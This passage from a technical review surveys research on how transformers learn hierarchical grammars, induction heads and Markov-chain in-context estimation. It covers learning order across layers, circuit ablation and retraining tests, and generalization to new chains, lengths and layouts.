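| Leaves linked only through the root ($k=2$) | 73% |
| Pairs of leaves, but no link between the two pairs beyond the root ($k=1$) | 79% |
| Full tree ($k=0$) | 50% |

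Comparing a model's predictions with each version during training therefore shows which levels it has learned so far.

### The order over time

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a four-level tree with four symbols. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, feed-forward layers and no causal mask, and they trained all its weights together with Adam. When it was trained to fill in a hidden leaf, its predictions first came closest to belief propagation at $k=4$, then at $k=3$, and so on down to the full tree. The model learned short-range structure first and added one level at a time.

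A second task, naming the root, gave a similar but less clear order. In this task, the label directly provides information from the top of the tree, and training took about 10 passes through the data instead of about 1,000.

The trained models matched the accuracy of belief propagation, and their probabilities were close to the exact ones, although each training example gave only a single correct answer. Models trained on filtered data and tested on the full tree matched the accuracy of the filtered algorithm, which is not the best one for the full tree. These results are good evidence that training finds a close approximation to the inference rule for the data the model was trained on.

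### Why the lower levels come first

The random hierarchy model, a related kind of data, suggests a reason for the order. As Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, define it, each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely production rules, chosen at random when the grammar is created. Let $C$ be the difference between the probability of seeing two particular tokens together and the probability if they were independent. Averaged over grammars,

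$$\langle C^2\rangle\approx\frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of links between the two tokens in the tree and $f$ is the fraction of possible child groups that the grammar uses. In a binary tree, siblings are two links apart and cousins four. With $m=8$, the typical correlation between cousins is an eighth of that between siblings. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of sequences, so detecting the weaker correlation takes about 64 times as many.

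Learning one level makes the next level easier to detect. The cousins' parent is three links from the token to be predicted, so once a model represents that parent, the relevant squared correlation is eight times larger than for the cousins.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can exploit this kind of signal, but in a convolutional network, not a transformer. The network has one layer for each of the $L$ levels, and its filters already group the tokens into the right blocks. The layers are trained one at a time from the bottom, and each learns to predict the root label from the first block at its level. Training needs roughly $m^L$ labelled sequences. This scheme fixes in advance which layer learns each level and in what order, so the theorem can't show that attention layers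 trained together would develop the same assignment or order.

### Which level sits in which layer

Garnier-Brun and colleagues used attention maps and probes to study where in the network their models process each level of the tree. In the model trained to fill in leaves, early attention layers mostly mixed neighbouring positions and later ones mixed larger blocks. Models trained on filtered data attended only within blocks of up to about $2^{\ell-k}$ tokens, the range over which the filtered tree still has strong correlations. With all levels filtered out, attention was nearly uniform.

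Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze the model and trained small networks, called probes, to predict a leaf's ancestors from its vector at each layer. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level that matched the layer and fell for higher ones. The pattern held when they trained the probes on only the first and last positions and tested them at every position, so the probes were probably not reconstructing the tree by themselves.

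However, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The number of layers also matters less than the pattern suggests. On the root task, models with fewer than four layers could reach perfect accuracy. Three layers needed about as much data as four, and only the one-layer model needed far more. This shows that one layer per level isn't always necessary, though the result may not carry over to filling in a single leaf, because the models in the root task pass all their final vectors to the output together.

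### Belief propagation in one upward pass

Garnier-Brun and colleagues construct a transformer that needs only $\ell$ layers to do belief propagation on a tree with $\ell$ levels. The ordinary algorithm goes up the tree and back down, which would seem to need $2\ell$ layers.

Each token attends to its sibling in the first layer, to the neighbouring pair in the second, and to the neighbouring block of four in the third. The range keeps doubling at each layer, as in the constructions for multi-hop lookup. The feed-forward layer then multiplies the messages and applies the production table. It can compute products from squares, because $(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2=2xy$.

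To avoid the downward pass, each token keeps a separate answer for every possible value of its ancestor. In the sequence A B B with a hidden fourth leaf, the first layer stores two possibilities for that leaf. If its parent is A, the leaf is B with weight 0.1, and if its parent is B, the leaf is A with weight 0.5. The second layer then uses the left parent, which is B. If the root is A, the right parent must be B, so leaf A gets weight $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. If the root is B, the right parent must be A, so leaf B gets weight $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. Adding over the roots and normalizing gives each symbol probability 1/2, as before.

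With $q$ symbols, this takes $q^2+2q+\ell$ numbers per token, which is 28 for the trees in the experiments. The trained models had 128 available.

The construction fits the attention maps, but any computation that combines nearby tokens before distant ones could produce similar maps and probe results. Garnier-Brun and colleagues present the construction as a proof that $\ell$ layers can be enough, not as an exact account of the trained model. A stronger test would be to replace one stored message with another and check whether the prediction changes as belief propagation requires.

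### A blurred match in a deeper tree

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, looked for the same correspondence in a five-layer GPT-2-style model with a causal mask. They trained it to predict each token in 32-token sequences generated by a five-level random hierarchy model with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol. They then fitted each activation vector as a sum of contributions from all 63 nodes of the tree.

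The first two layers matched the simple picture of one level per layer well. In layer 1, every second position encoded the parent of the pair that ended there, and in layer 2, every fourth position encoded the grandparent. Layers 3 and 4 matched less well. For example, layer 3 already held part of a symbol that should have appeared only in layer 4.

The order over time was much clearer. The loss went through a series of plateaus, each at the value calculated for a predictor that uses only the lower levels and treats larger blocks as independent. Cagnetta and Acevedo also measured how similar layer 4's activations were at positions a given distance apart. At first, only neighbouring positions had noticeably similar activations. The similarity then extended to a distance of three and later to seven, the distances at which the last visible token exits successively larger branches of the tree.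 So layer 4's activations changed at several stages, not just when the model learned the fourth level. Since the residual stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward, this doesn't show which layer's weights caused the changes.

A gradual build-up across layers also appears in other work. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) finds that information used by classical parsing algorithms emerges progressively through the layers of transformers trained on artificial grammars. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. They found that features in deeper layers tended to stay active over longer stretches of text, though the trend levelled off or reversed slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Ordinary text has no known tree to compare with, so these results can't establish that layers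 match its levels.

### Trees whose shape varies

In all these artificial experiments, the tree always has the same shape, so a fixed position always belongs to the same branch, whereas the trees of real sentences vary in shape. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol produce either two or three children. The triple *abc* may then be one unit, or *a* may be the end of one unit and *bc* the next.

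They give an algorithm that learns the rules from sentences and root labels alone. It measures how each adjacent pair of tokens correlates with the label, discards pairs with weak correlations and groups the rest by correlation pattern, which is the same for pairs with the same parent. For triples, it first subtracts the correlations that come from the pairs inside them. It then replaces the tokens with their possible parents and repeats the process one level up.

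If each symbol has $m_2$ rules with two children and $m_3$ with three, the algorithm needs a number of labelled sentences of order

$$v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}$$

for a fixed depth $L$. Convolutional networks followed this prediction closely, including a case where it grows as $v^5$. Transformers also agreed with it, but only in a test with $m_2=1$, where the last factor is always 1. The transformer result therefore doesn't test how the cost grows from one level to the next through $m_2$. Parley and colleagues state that their theory describes an algorithm and not gradient descent.

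### Inside-outside computation in the middle and at the end

When the shape of the tree is unknown, the exact method is the inside-outside algorithm, which extends belief propagation. Its inside pass calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of tokens. This also produces false candidates, such as a pair of tokens that only looks like a unit. The outside pass uses the rest of the sentence to rule these out and reach a final prediction.

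In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of such sentences. The grammar had three levels, eight symbols per level and 1,872 possible tree shapes. He tested the models on sentences in which every symbol had three children, a shape found in about one in 10,000 training sentences. The table gives the approximate loss at each stage, calculated from his formulas, and the training step at which he examined the model.

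| What the model uses | Loss in nats | Step examined |
|---|---|---|
| Last two tokens, with pairs and triples confused | 1.21 | 1,024 |
| Last two tokens, with triples recognised | 0.69 | 16,384 |
| Bottom two levels | 0.35 | 262,144 |
| All three levels | 0.26 | 2,097,152 |

Probes detected the hidden symbols in the order these stages require. For example, the model began to recognise final triples when its activations came to represent the parent of the preceding triple. If the preceding triple is a real unit, the final three tokens very probably are too.

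The levels were therefore learned in order, but whether each level corresponded to one layer depended on the data. When every training sentence had the same tree, the correspondence was almost perfect in a three-layer model, where the best prediction available at stage $k$ could already be read from layer $k$. With varying trees, Parley used models with 6 and 12 layers. The highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle of each network, near layer 3 in the smaller model and layer 6 in the larger one, and the second half gradually improved the prediction of the last token.

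This division resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass, but the probes don't show that the model carries out the algorithm's exact steps. Three layers were apparently too few for varying trees, because none of the three-layer models reached the best loss, even after about 10 million steps. Parley conjectures that four is the minimum. Six layers trained more reliably than four, and 12 brought almost no further benefit.

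### Sparse grammars skip the stages

The learning order isn't universal either. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) varies how many rules each symbol effectively uses. Each sequence has four tokens generated from a two-level binary tree with $V$ symbols, and a two-layer transformer has to predict the last token from the first three.

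In a dense grammar, where the effective number of rules per symbol grows roughly as $V^{1.28}$, the model first learned to predict the last token from its sibling. It used the other two tokens only after a long plateau. In a sparse grammar, where each symbol has only a few common rules, the loss fell to its minimum in a single descent.

| Grammar | Predicting from the sibling | Using the full context | Effect of doubling $V$ |
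|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | About $V$ steps | About $V^3$ steps | 2 and 8 times as long |
| Sparse | About $\sqrt V$ steps | About $\sqrt V$ steps | 1.4 times as long |

The powers come from fits across vocabulary sizes of 12 to 64 symbols, and the cubic one is uncertain, at $3.04\pm0.34$. With an intermediate grammar, the two stages were closer together, with powers of about 0.7 and 2.1.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the first power in each row by analyzing a table of scores trained by Adam. Adam changes each score at a rate proportional to $\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average gradient and $\sigma$ is the noise, so moving a score a distance $D$ takes time of order $D\sigma/|\mu|$. In a sparse grammar, $\mu$ is about $1/V$, $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt V$ and $D$ grows only logarithmically, so the time is of order $\sqrt V$, ignoring the logarithm. In a dense grammar, a weaker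 correlation reduces both $|\mu|$ and $D$. These effects cancel, leaving a time of order $V$. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the same argument gives $V$ for sparse grammars and $V^2$ for dense ones, so these powers depend on the optimizer. The argument doesn't explain the $V^3$ stage.

For sparse grammars, it also matters less which layer learns which level, because one attention layer learned them as well as two did, and almost as fast. But on the intermediate grammar, a one-layer model stalled before reaching the best loss. In the extreme case where every symbol has exactly one rule, the root determines the whole sequence, so a model could learn the $V$ possible sequences without representing the hidden symbols. The staged runs described earlier used grammars with more choice, such as the trees of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, which have four possible pairs per symbol.

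A model trained on a task that requires a tree can still learn a much simpler rule. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained on trees with three children per node did about as well as a predictor that only added up the leaves. Shuffling the leaves didn't change the transformer's accuracy, although exact evaluation of the tree scored only 65.8% on shuffled leaves at depth 4 and 56.4% at depth 6. The transformer had apparently never learned which leaves belonged together.

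## Do trained transformers contain the circuits the proofs describe?

A proof about a model with most of its weights frozen describes a full model only if ordinary training leads to the same solution. Researchers have checked this in three ways. The easiest is to plot the trained weights and compare them with the proof's construction. Ablation is a stronger test, in which deleting the predicted parts should destroy the behaviour and deleting everything else should leave it intact. The most demanding test is to retrain the model but train only the predicted weights. If that run resembles the original, the other weights didn't have to change for the model to learn the circuit, which ablating a trained model can't show.

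### The hidden graph in the trained weights

Nichani and colleagues trained all the blocks of a two-layer disentangled transformer together for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps, on sequences of 20 tokens drawn from an alphabet of ten. All three weight matrices started at zero, so training had to find the copying and matching that are built into the theorem's setup. Only three blocks grew, and they hold 600 of the 5,700 entries in the three matrices. The position block in the first layer came to resemble the graph's adjacency matrix, a table that marks each position's parent. The other two blocks approached the identity matrix, which matches each token with itself and copies it unchanged. The same pattern appeared for a random graph, a Markov chain and a list of input-output pairs.

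Across 20 random graphs with three token types, the first layer gave the true parent 84% of its attention on average, compared with about 14% under uniform attention. The attention pattern clearly reflects the graph, though less sharply than in the ideal construction, where the parent gets all the attention.

Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with random fixed embeddings and a feed-forward layer between the attention layers. Its average first-layer attention again approximated the graph. In the random graph, however, positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, whereas in the proof they attend to everything equally.

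For tokens with several parents, they trained models with as many heads per layer as there were parents. They tried three graphs: trigrams, 4-grams, and a graph in which position $i$ depends on positions $i-1$ and $\lfloor (i-1)/2\rfloor$. In each case, every first-layer head learned a different parent. Random initial attention weights with a standard deviation of only 0.01 were enough to make the heads diverge. The n-gram proof by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, by contrast, requires each head to start with nearly all its attention on its assigned position.

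Joint training can produce a less tidy circuit than a staged proof predicts, even in the same simplified model. When Chen, Sheen and colleagues trained all the parts together, other sets of positions kept a large share of the selection weight.

### Deleting everything except the predicted directions

Musat and colleagues turned their theory of invariant manifolds into a method for finding circuits. They project a model's trained weights onto the manifold's elementary actions, or directions. They then repeatedly delete the direction whose removal raises the loss least, and stop when any further deletion would raise the loss beyond a set limit.

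They applied the method to two five-layer models with one head per layer, trained on two-hop lookup with both one-hop and two-hop answers as targets. The table shows accuracy as they removed more of each model.

| Weights kept | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Projection onto all 1,428 directions | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Directions left after pruning | 92.2% (7 directions) | 84.4% (5 directions) |
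| The four expected directions | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The projection cost no accuracy, so whatever lay outside the manifold wasn't important for the task. The pruned circuit in Model 2 is simple enough to trace. Suppose the context contains the pairs "b c" and then "a b", and the query is "a", so the two-hop answer is "c":

1. The first layer stores each token's predecessor, so the position of "c" now also holds "b", and the position of "b" in the second pair also holds "a".
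2. In the second layer, that later "b" searches for a position that stores "b", finds "c" and copies it.
3. In the third layer, the query "a" searches for a position that stores "a". It finds the later "b" and copies the "c" that is already waiting there.

This is the doubling strategy from the constructions for k-hop lookup, and it uses three layers, the number that Sanford and colleagues' formula gives for two hops. The order of the data made this strategy possible, because the pair for the second hop always came earlier in the context than the pair for the first. In the opposite order, the causal mask would have prevented "b" from attending to "c". Model 1's circuit used layers 1, 3 and 4, and its last head compared positions instead of tokens.

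However, the minimal construction leaves out three directions that Model 1 needed and one that Model 2 needed. In Model 2, the extra direction gives a negative score to tokens identical to the current one, which discourages a position from attending to itself. Without the extra directions, accuracy falls by 33 percentage points in Model 1 and 13 in Model 2, although Musat and colleagues describe their benefit as marginal in the main text. A proof that tracks only the four expected directions would miss a substantial part of what these models learned.

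The retraining test succeeded on a simpler task, in-context bigrams. Training with only the four coordinates of the induction head and the memorised answer closely reproduced the full run. Deleting everything else from the fully trained model even lowered its training loss, from 1.41 to 1.06. But this model was built to meet the theory's assumptions, so the test was easier to pass than it would be in an ordinary transformer.

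### Four circuits in one architecture

Gibson and colleagues studied a more standard model, with learned embeddings, feed-forward layers and the AdamW optimizer. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and they trained it on a fixed collection of ten-state Markov chains. Its predictions resemble one of four rules, depending on the size of the collection and the length of training. Two rules use counts of tokens or pairs of tokens in the context and work for any chain. The other two use those counts to identify which training chain produced the sequence, then retrieve that chain's transition table from the weights.

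| Rule | First attention layer | What the later parts do |
|---|---|---|
| Count tokens | Averages over the context | A feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Count pairs | Attends to the previous token | The second head finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current token |
| Recognise the chain from token counts | Averages over the context | Feed-forward layers retrieve the stored table |
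| Recognise the chain from pairs | Attends to the previous token | The second head averages over all pairs, and a feed-forward layer retrieves the stored table |

To track the circuits, Gibson and colleagues measured how much the first layer attends to the previous token and how much the second layer attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also estimated how many positions each layer effectively attends to. These measures changed at the same points in training as the predictions did.

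They also tested individual connections between components by replacing the vector passing along a connection with its average over a batch and measuring how much the predictions changed. After minor alterations, the circuits they traced this way kept much of the full model's performance on their own.

The pair-counting circuit is the induction head that the proofs describe, except that its queries, keys and values pass mainly through the first feed-forward layer, which an induction head doesn't need.

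The circuit that recognises chains from pairs also contains a previous-token head, so finding such a head doesn't establish that the model has an induction head. This circuit's second attention layer spreads attention widely, much like an untrained one, but the average it computes identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the model switched to the other chain's transition table.

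### A helpful push from a path the circuit doesn't use

For very large collections of chains, Gibson and colleagues used symmetry to reduce the attention layers to a few numbers, and two of these dominate the change from counting tokens to counting pairs. One is $\delta$, the first layer's preference for the previous token. The other is $\beta$, the second layer's matching strength. Near the token-counting plateau, the loss is approximately

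$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-c_\beta\,\beta-c_\delta\,\delta-c\,\beta\delta,\qquad c>0 .$$

The last term alone would make the plateau a saddle, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ could just as well both become negative. The linear terms are small but tilt the loss towards positive values, which produce an induction head. For sequences of length $N$, their leading parts are

$$c_\beta\approx\frac{I}{3N}\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N\Big),\qquad c_\delta\approx\frac{F}{3N}.$$

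The quantity $I$ is the same as Chen, Sheen and colleagues' modified chi-squared criterion for the previous token. The sum in brackets arises because the output of an untrained first layer at each position $i$ includes the previous token with weight $1/i$.

$F$, about 0.08 here, measures how much more often than chance a chain returns to the same state after two steps. Because of these returns, the next token matches the one before the current token slightly more often than chance, so sending the first head's output straight to the prediction reduces the loss. The finished induction head doesn't use this direct route. In Nichani and colleagues' reduced model, the output reads only from the second layer, so the first layer doesn't get the early gradient that this route provides.

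Gibson and colleagues tested this account by redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence at random, which removes the effect of $F$. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time, but $\delta$ grew with the square of training time because $\delta$ now depended on $\beta$. This is better evidence than a plot of the final weights, since the theory correctly predicted how changing the data would alter the growth of $\delta$.

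The theory also predicts that the wait grows roughly as $N/\log N$ when the model makes one prediction per sequence, so going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make it about 3.3 times as long. A simplified transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent followed this scaling. It had no first feed-forward layer and used a simple relative position code. Gibson and colleagues state that the theory doesn't capture training with more sophisticated optimizers or position codes. In the label-recall task of Muşat and colleagues, the wait grows as $N^2$, probably because a longer list of item-label pairs still contains only one match, while a longer Markov sequence contains proportionally more.

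### Several circuits can solve the same task

Near the threshold of 94 chains, which circuit formed depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains. Some developed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. They explain this as a race in which the first circuit to improve predictions gets more of the gradient, which slows the other. Two interventions support this explanation. Weakening the gradient on previous-token attention, without changing the model's computation, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form. Giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that produced the sequence made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.

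With more than 94 chains but fewer than an estimated 7,000, the induction head forms first, but the memorising circuit eventually replaces it. The point in training at which a researcher inspects the weights can therefore affect which circuit they find as much as their method does.

A transformer can predict even new chains well without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head. Models trained on enough chains still learned to count pairs if the residual stream was about 100 numbers wide, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten transition table. They averaged codes for all the pairs, and the last feed-forward layer read off the relevant row. A convergence proof for an attention-only model can't cover this solution, because the model has no feed-forward layer to carry it out.

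Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) make a more general case in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, using bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. They prove that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the model still solves the task. In their experiments, ordinary training reached very different solutions even when they severely restricted the architecture. For such a task, a mismatch with one construction is weak evidence about whether the model has learned a correct algorithm.

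Attention maps also become harder to interpret after the first layer. In the sequence A B A C A B A, an induction head at position 7 attends to positions 2, 4 and 6. If the sequence is a Markov chain, the next token depends only on position 7, so treating the second layer's attention as a map of dependencies would give three wrong links and miss the right one. The first layer's attention does show the chain, because its input at each position contains only that position's own token. In deeper layers, every position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, and the attention weights alone don't show which part a head uses.

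### Induction circuits in language models

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence that language models build induction heads by composition. It examines models trained briefly on natural language (pre-pretraining) before ordinary pretraining. Removing both previous-token heads from one such model reduced an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The head's keys therefore depend on the earlier heads, as in the constructions. Its queries pass through the first feed-forward layer and another head in the same layer, which the minimal construction doesn't need.

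The paper also transplants the circuit into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words of pretraining, the transplanted circuit gave about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole donor model. The benefit was temporary. Starting from the full donor reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 45% after 10 million words but by only 1% after 300 million. The transplant shows that the circuit is useful on its own, but not how gradient descent builds it, because the circuit is already in place when training starts.

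Evidence about when induction heads form is broader but less detailed. Aoyama and colleagues give a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how much each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current token the first time. A high score shows that a head attends like an induction head, but not that a previous-token head supplies its keys. By this measure, none of their models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer developed induction heads. Larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but beyond 64 sequences per batch the final validation loss got worse.

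One of their experiments fits the toy theory poorly. They generated text in which the next token was independent of the current one, except where they inserted repetitions. In the most repetitive version, when a token recurred, the token that had followed it earlier did so again 90% of the time, so copying from the context should have helped a lot. But they found no induction heads using the attention measure, although other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour on some of the repetitive data. A theory based only on how useful copying is would predict induction heads here.

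Gibson and colleagues also predict that the circuit takes longer to form on longer sequences, even when the model makes a prediction at every position, but Aoyama and colleagues' language models formed it in fewer updates when contexts were longer. One likely reason is that a ten-state chain repeats its states within a few tokens, so it doesn't need a long context to supply matches. The evidence therefore supports the toy theories much better as descriptions of the circuit's parts than as predictions of when a language model will acquire it.

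## Do the learned circuits work on data unlike the training data?

If a model contains an induction head, we can predict how it will behave on sequences unlike its training data. Failures on these sequences can also reveal a circuit that ordinary test data would not. But data can be out-of-distribution in several ways, and even an ideal induction head should work in only some of these cases.

| What changes | Should an ideal induction head still work? | Reason |
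|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | Yes | It estimates them from the context |
| Tokens | Only if it can compare any two embeddings | A separate match score for each token leaves new tokens untrained |
| Sequence length | Yes, if it looks back by relative distance | A table of absolute positions has no trained entries for later positions |
| Causal graph | No | The first layer stores the graph in its weights |
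| Number of hops | No | Each hop needs the result of the previous search |

Real heads also have limited matching strength, so a single match gets a smaller share of the attention as the context grows. With $\beta=5$, it gets 60% among 100 positions but only 13% among 1,000. In a Markov chain, the number of matches grows in proportion to the sequence length, so matches and non-matches keep about the same shares of attention.

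### New transition tables and new graphs

Nichani and colleagues prove a guarantee for new transition probabilities. Take the model from their convergence theorem and a new table $\tilde\pi$ in which every transition has a probability of at least $\gamma/S$. With probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the sequence, the model's prediction $f$ satisfies

$$\max_{s'}\big|f(s_{1:T})_{s'}-\tilde\pi(s'\mid s_T)\big|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} .$$

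The new table only has to meet the lower limit on the probabilities. In the earlier two-token example, both tokens were equally common under every training table, but the theorem would also cover a table in which A follows either token with probability 0.8 and so makes up most of the sequence.

This works because the finished circuit estimates the new table by counting transitions in the context. Its weights contain no transition probabilities. The bound shrinks as slowly as the bound for familiar tables, so it guarantees little at realistic lengths.

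The circuit fails when the dependency graph changes. Suppose a model learned a chain in which each token depends on the previous one, and we test it on sequences in which each token depends on the token two back. Each test sequence then consists of two interleaved chains. The first head still copies the previous token, which belongs to the other chain and carries no information about the current one. The second head averages the tokens that directly followed earlier copies of the last token. This average approaches the overall token frequencies, so the induction head acts as a unigram predictor, and a longer context doesn't help. To handle both graphs, a model would have to infer the graph from the context, which is the problem *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies.

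### How many chains must a model see?

The theorem assumes that training draws a new table for every sequence. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) limited training to between 1 and 10,000 tables, each with 30 states. They varied the model's width from 8 to 512 and tested every model on unseen tables.

Wide models trained on few chains memorised them and spread their attention evenly over the context. Models with a width of up to about 32 learned neither the training chains nor a general rule, even with many chains. With enough width and enough chains, the models switched abruptly to estimating new tables, and the attention pattern of an induction head appeared. This agrees with Gibson and colleagues' finding that memorising and induction circuits compete.

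Lepage and colleagues also trained models on a single chain by renaming its states at random for each sequence, which made a memorised transition such as "state 4 usually leads to state 9" useless in the next sequence. These models did about as well on unseen chains as models trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Thirty states can be renamed in $30!$ ways (about $2.7\times10^{32}$), so one chain provides plenty of variety.

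Performance on unseen chains can both rise and fall during training, as it did for models trained on 128 chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). A memorising circuit like the one that eventually replaces the induction head in Gibson and colleagues' models could cause this. A single test at the end of training might therefore miss a general solution that existed earlier.

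### Changing the prior and the number of states

Lepage and colleagues had drawn their training tables from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha=0.1$, which makes most transitions rare. They then tested the models on chains drawn with larger $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increased, the error of models with ordinary learned embeddings rose considerably.

An induction head that smooths its counts by adding a constant should have some trouble here, because the best constant is $\alpha$ itself. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens with 30 states, each state occurs about 33 times. The best estimate then gives 8% of its weight to a uniform guess at $\alpha=0.1$ and 48% at $\alpha=1$, with the rest going to the counts. A model that learned its smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$ would therefore give the counts too much weight at $\alpha=1$. The estimator that Lepage and colleagues used for comparison was given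 the correct $\alpha$, which was an advantage over the models.

Incorrect smoothing can't explain all of the error, because another kind of embedding reduced it. In every sequence, Lepage and colleagues gave the states new random vectors that were orthogonal to one another. This forces the model to learn a general way to compare vectors instead of a separate match for each state. These models did slightly worse near the training value of $\alpha$, but their error grew less as $\alpha$ increased.

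They also handled more than twice as many states as in training, with only slightly more error than the comparison estimator. Models with learned embeddings got worse with fewer states and couldn't process extra states, because they had no embeddings for them. These results are the clearest evidence that an induction circuit can work with new tokens if training prevents the model from relying on familiar ones.

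To train with random embeddings, Lepage and colleagues used four layers instead of two and twice as many steps. Induction heads also failed to form until the researchers added empty dimensions to each embedding. They suggest that without these dimensions, copying one token into another's position destroys the information that identifies both.

### When a positional shortcut replaces the induction head

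A model can also fail because its training sequences always have the same layout. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to return the token that followed it the first time. In training, each sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between the first answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position $\ell+2$, exactly halfway between the first token and the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$.

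The model can therefore find the answer by matching the trigger or by going to the middle of the sequence. Take $\ell=3$ and let A be the trigger:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | c | f | d | A | g | b | e | h | A |
| Test sequence | c | A | g | f | d | b | e | h | A |

In the training sequence, an induction head returns g because g followed A, and the shortcut returns g because g is at position 5. In the test sequence, the induction head still returns g, but the shortcut returns d. Test data with the training layout could not distinguish the two rules, because both would give the same answers.

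Kawata and colleagues prove which rule wins in a one-layer model after one large gradient step on the value matrix and another on the query-key matrix. The second step strengthens both rules at once. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$ in training, the two strengths are roughly

$$\text{position link for length }\ell:\ \frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3},\qquad \text{trigger link}:\ \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_\ell\frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3},$$

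where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of possible triggers. Every length has its own position link, so varied lengths divide that signal. A given trigger is matched in the same way at every length, so its signal adds up, but more possible triggers leave fewer examples of each.

Comparing the strengths gives their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

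There are provably two thresholds for $R$, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R$ is below the lower threshold, the model gives the right answer for every arrangement that fits within the maximum length, including sequences longer than those in training. The model fails on some arrangements if $R$ is above the upper threshold.

With a single length, $R=1$. With six equally likely lengths, $R$ is 0.41 for lengths 1 to 6, 0.27 for lengths 3 to 8 and 0.20 for lengths 10 to 15. Longer sequences therefore help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

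Simply widening the range can be very inefficient. If the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ and we allow five triggers, equally likely lengths starting at 1 must extend to 83. Kawata and colleagues show that the distribution that minimizes the average computation per sequence gives length $\ell$ a probability proportional to $\ell$ and stops at $N_{\text{trg}}$. For five triggers, it needs only lengths 1 to 5, with probabilities of 1/15 to 5/15. This measure doesn't account for how many sequences training needs.

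The shortcut also fails because the trigger itself becomes linked to the positions where answers appeared in training, most strongly to the earliest one. On a sequence longer than any in training, the final position has no learned link to the middle, but the trigger can still draw attention to one of these positions. In experiments, Kawata and colleagues saw models return either the middle token or the token at the earliest of these positions. Both errors became rarer as the range of lengths widened.

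A three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, trained with AdamW, followed the same trend with a less sharp transition. All these tests moved the first trigger but kept the total length within the training range, so they support the prediction about rearranged sequences but not the one about longer sequences.

The one-layer model also receives the previous token as part of its input, so it doesn't need to learn a previous-token head. An ordinary transformer has to learn that head, and the shortcut is available before it does. The theorem may therefore underestimate how much diversity a composed circuit needs.

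### Longer sequences

Chen and colleagues trained their n-gram model on sequences of 100 tokens with a prior of $\alpha=0.01$, then tested it on sequences of 10 to 1,000 tokens with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2. The loss generally fell as the sequences got longer, though at $\alpha=0.2$ it rose slightly just past 100 tokens before falling again.

This was a fairly easy test of length generalization. The copying heads use relative distances within a window of three tokens, so a longer sequence doesn't involve any untrained position scores. The parents also stayed at the same distances. A longer context provides more evidence, so the loss could fall even if the model didn't use that evidence as well as it could.

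Ordinary transformers are less reliable. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained models on one-hop lookup with input sizes of 8 to 32 and tested them at sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five random seeds each. In only five combinations did any seed stay above their 90% accuracy threshold at every size, and the successful models used relative position encodings. (Two-hop lookup was already difficult at the training sizes.)

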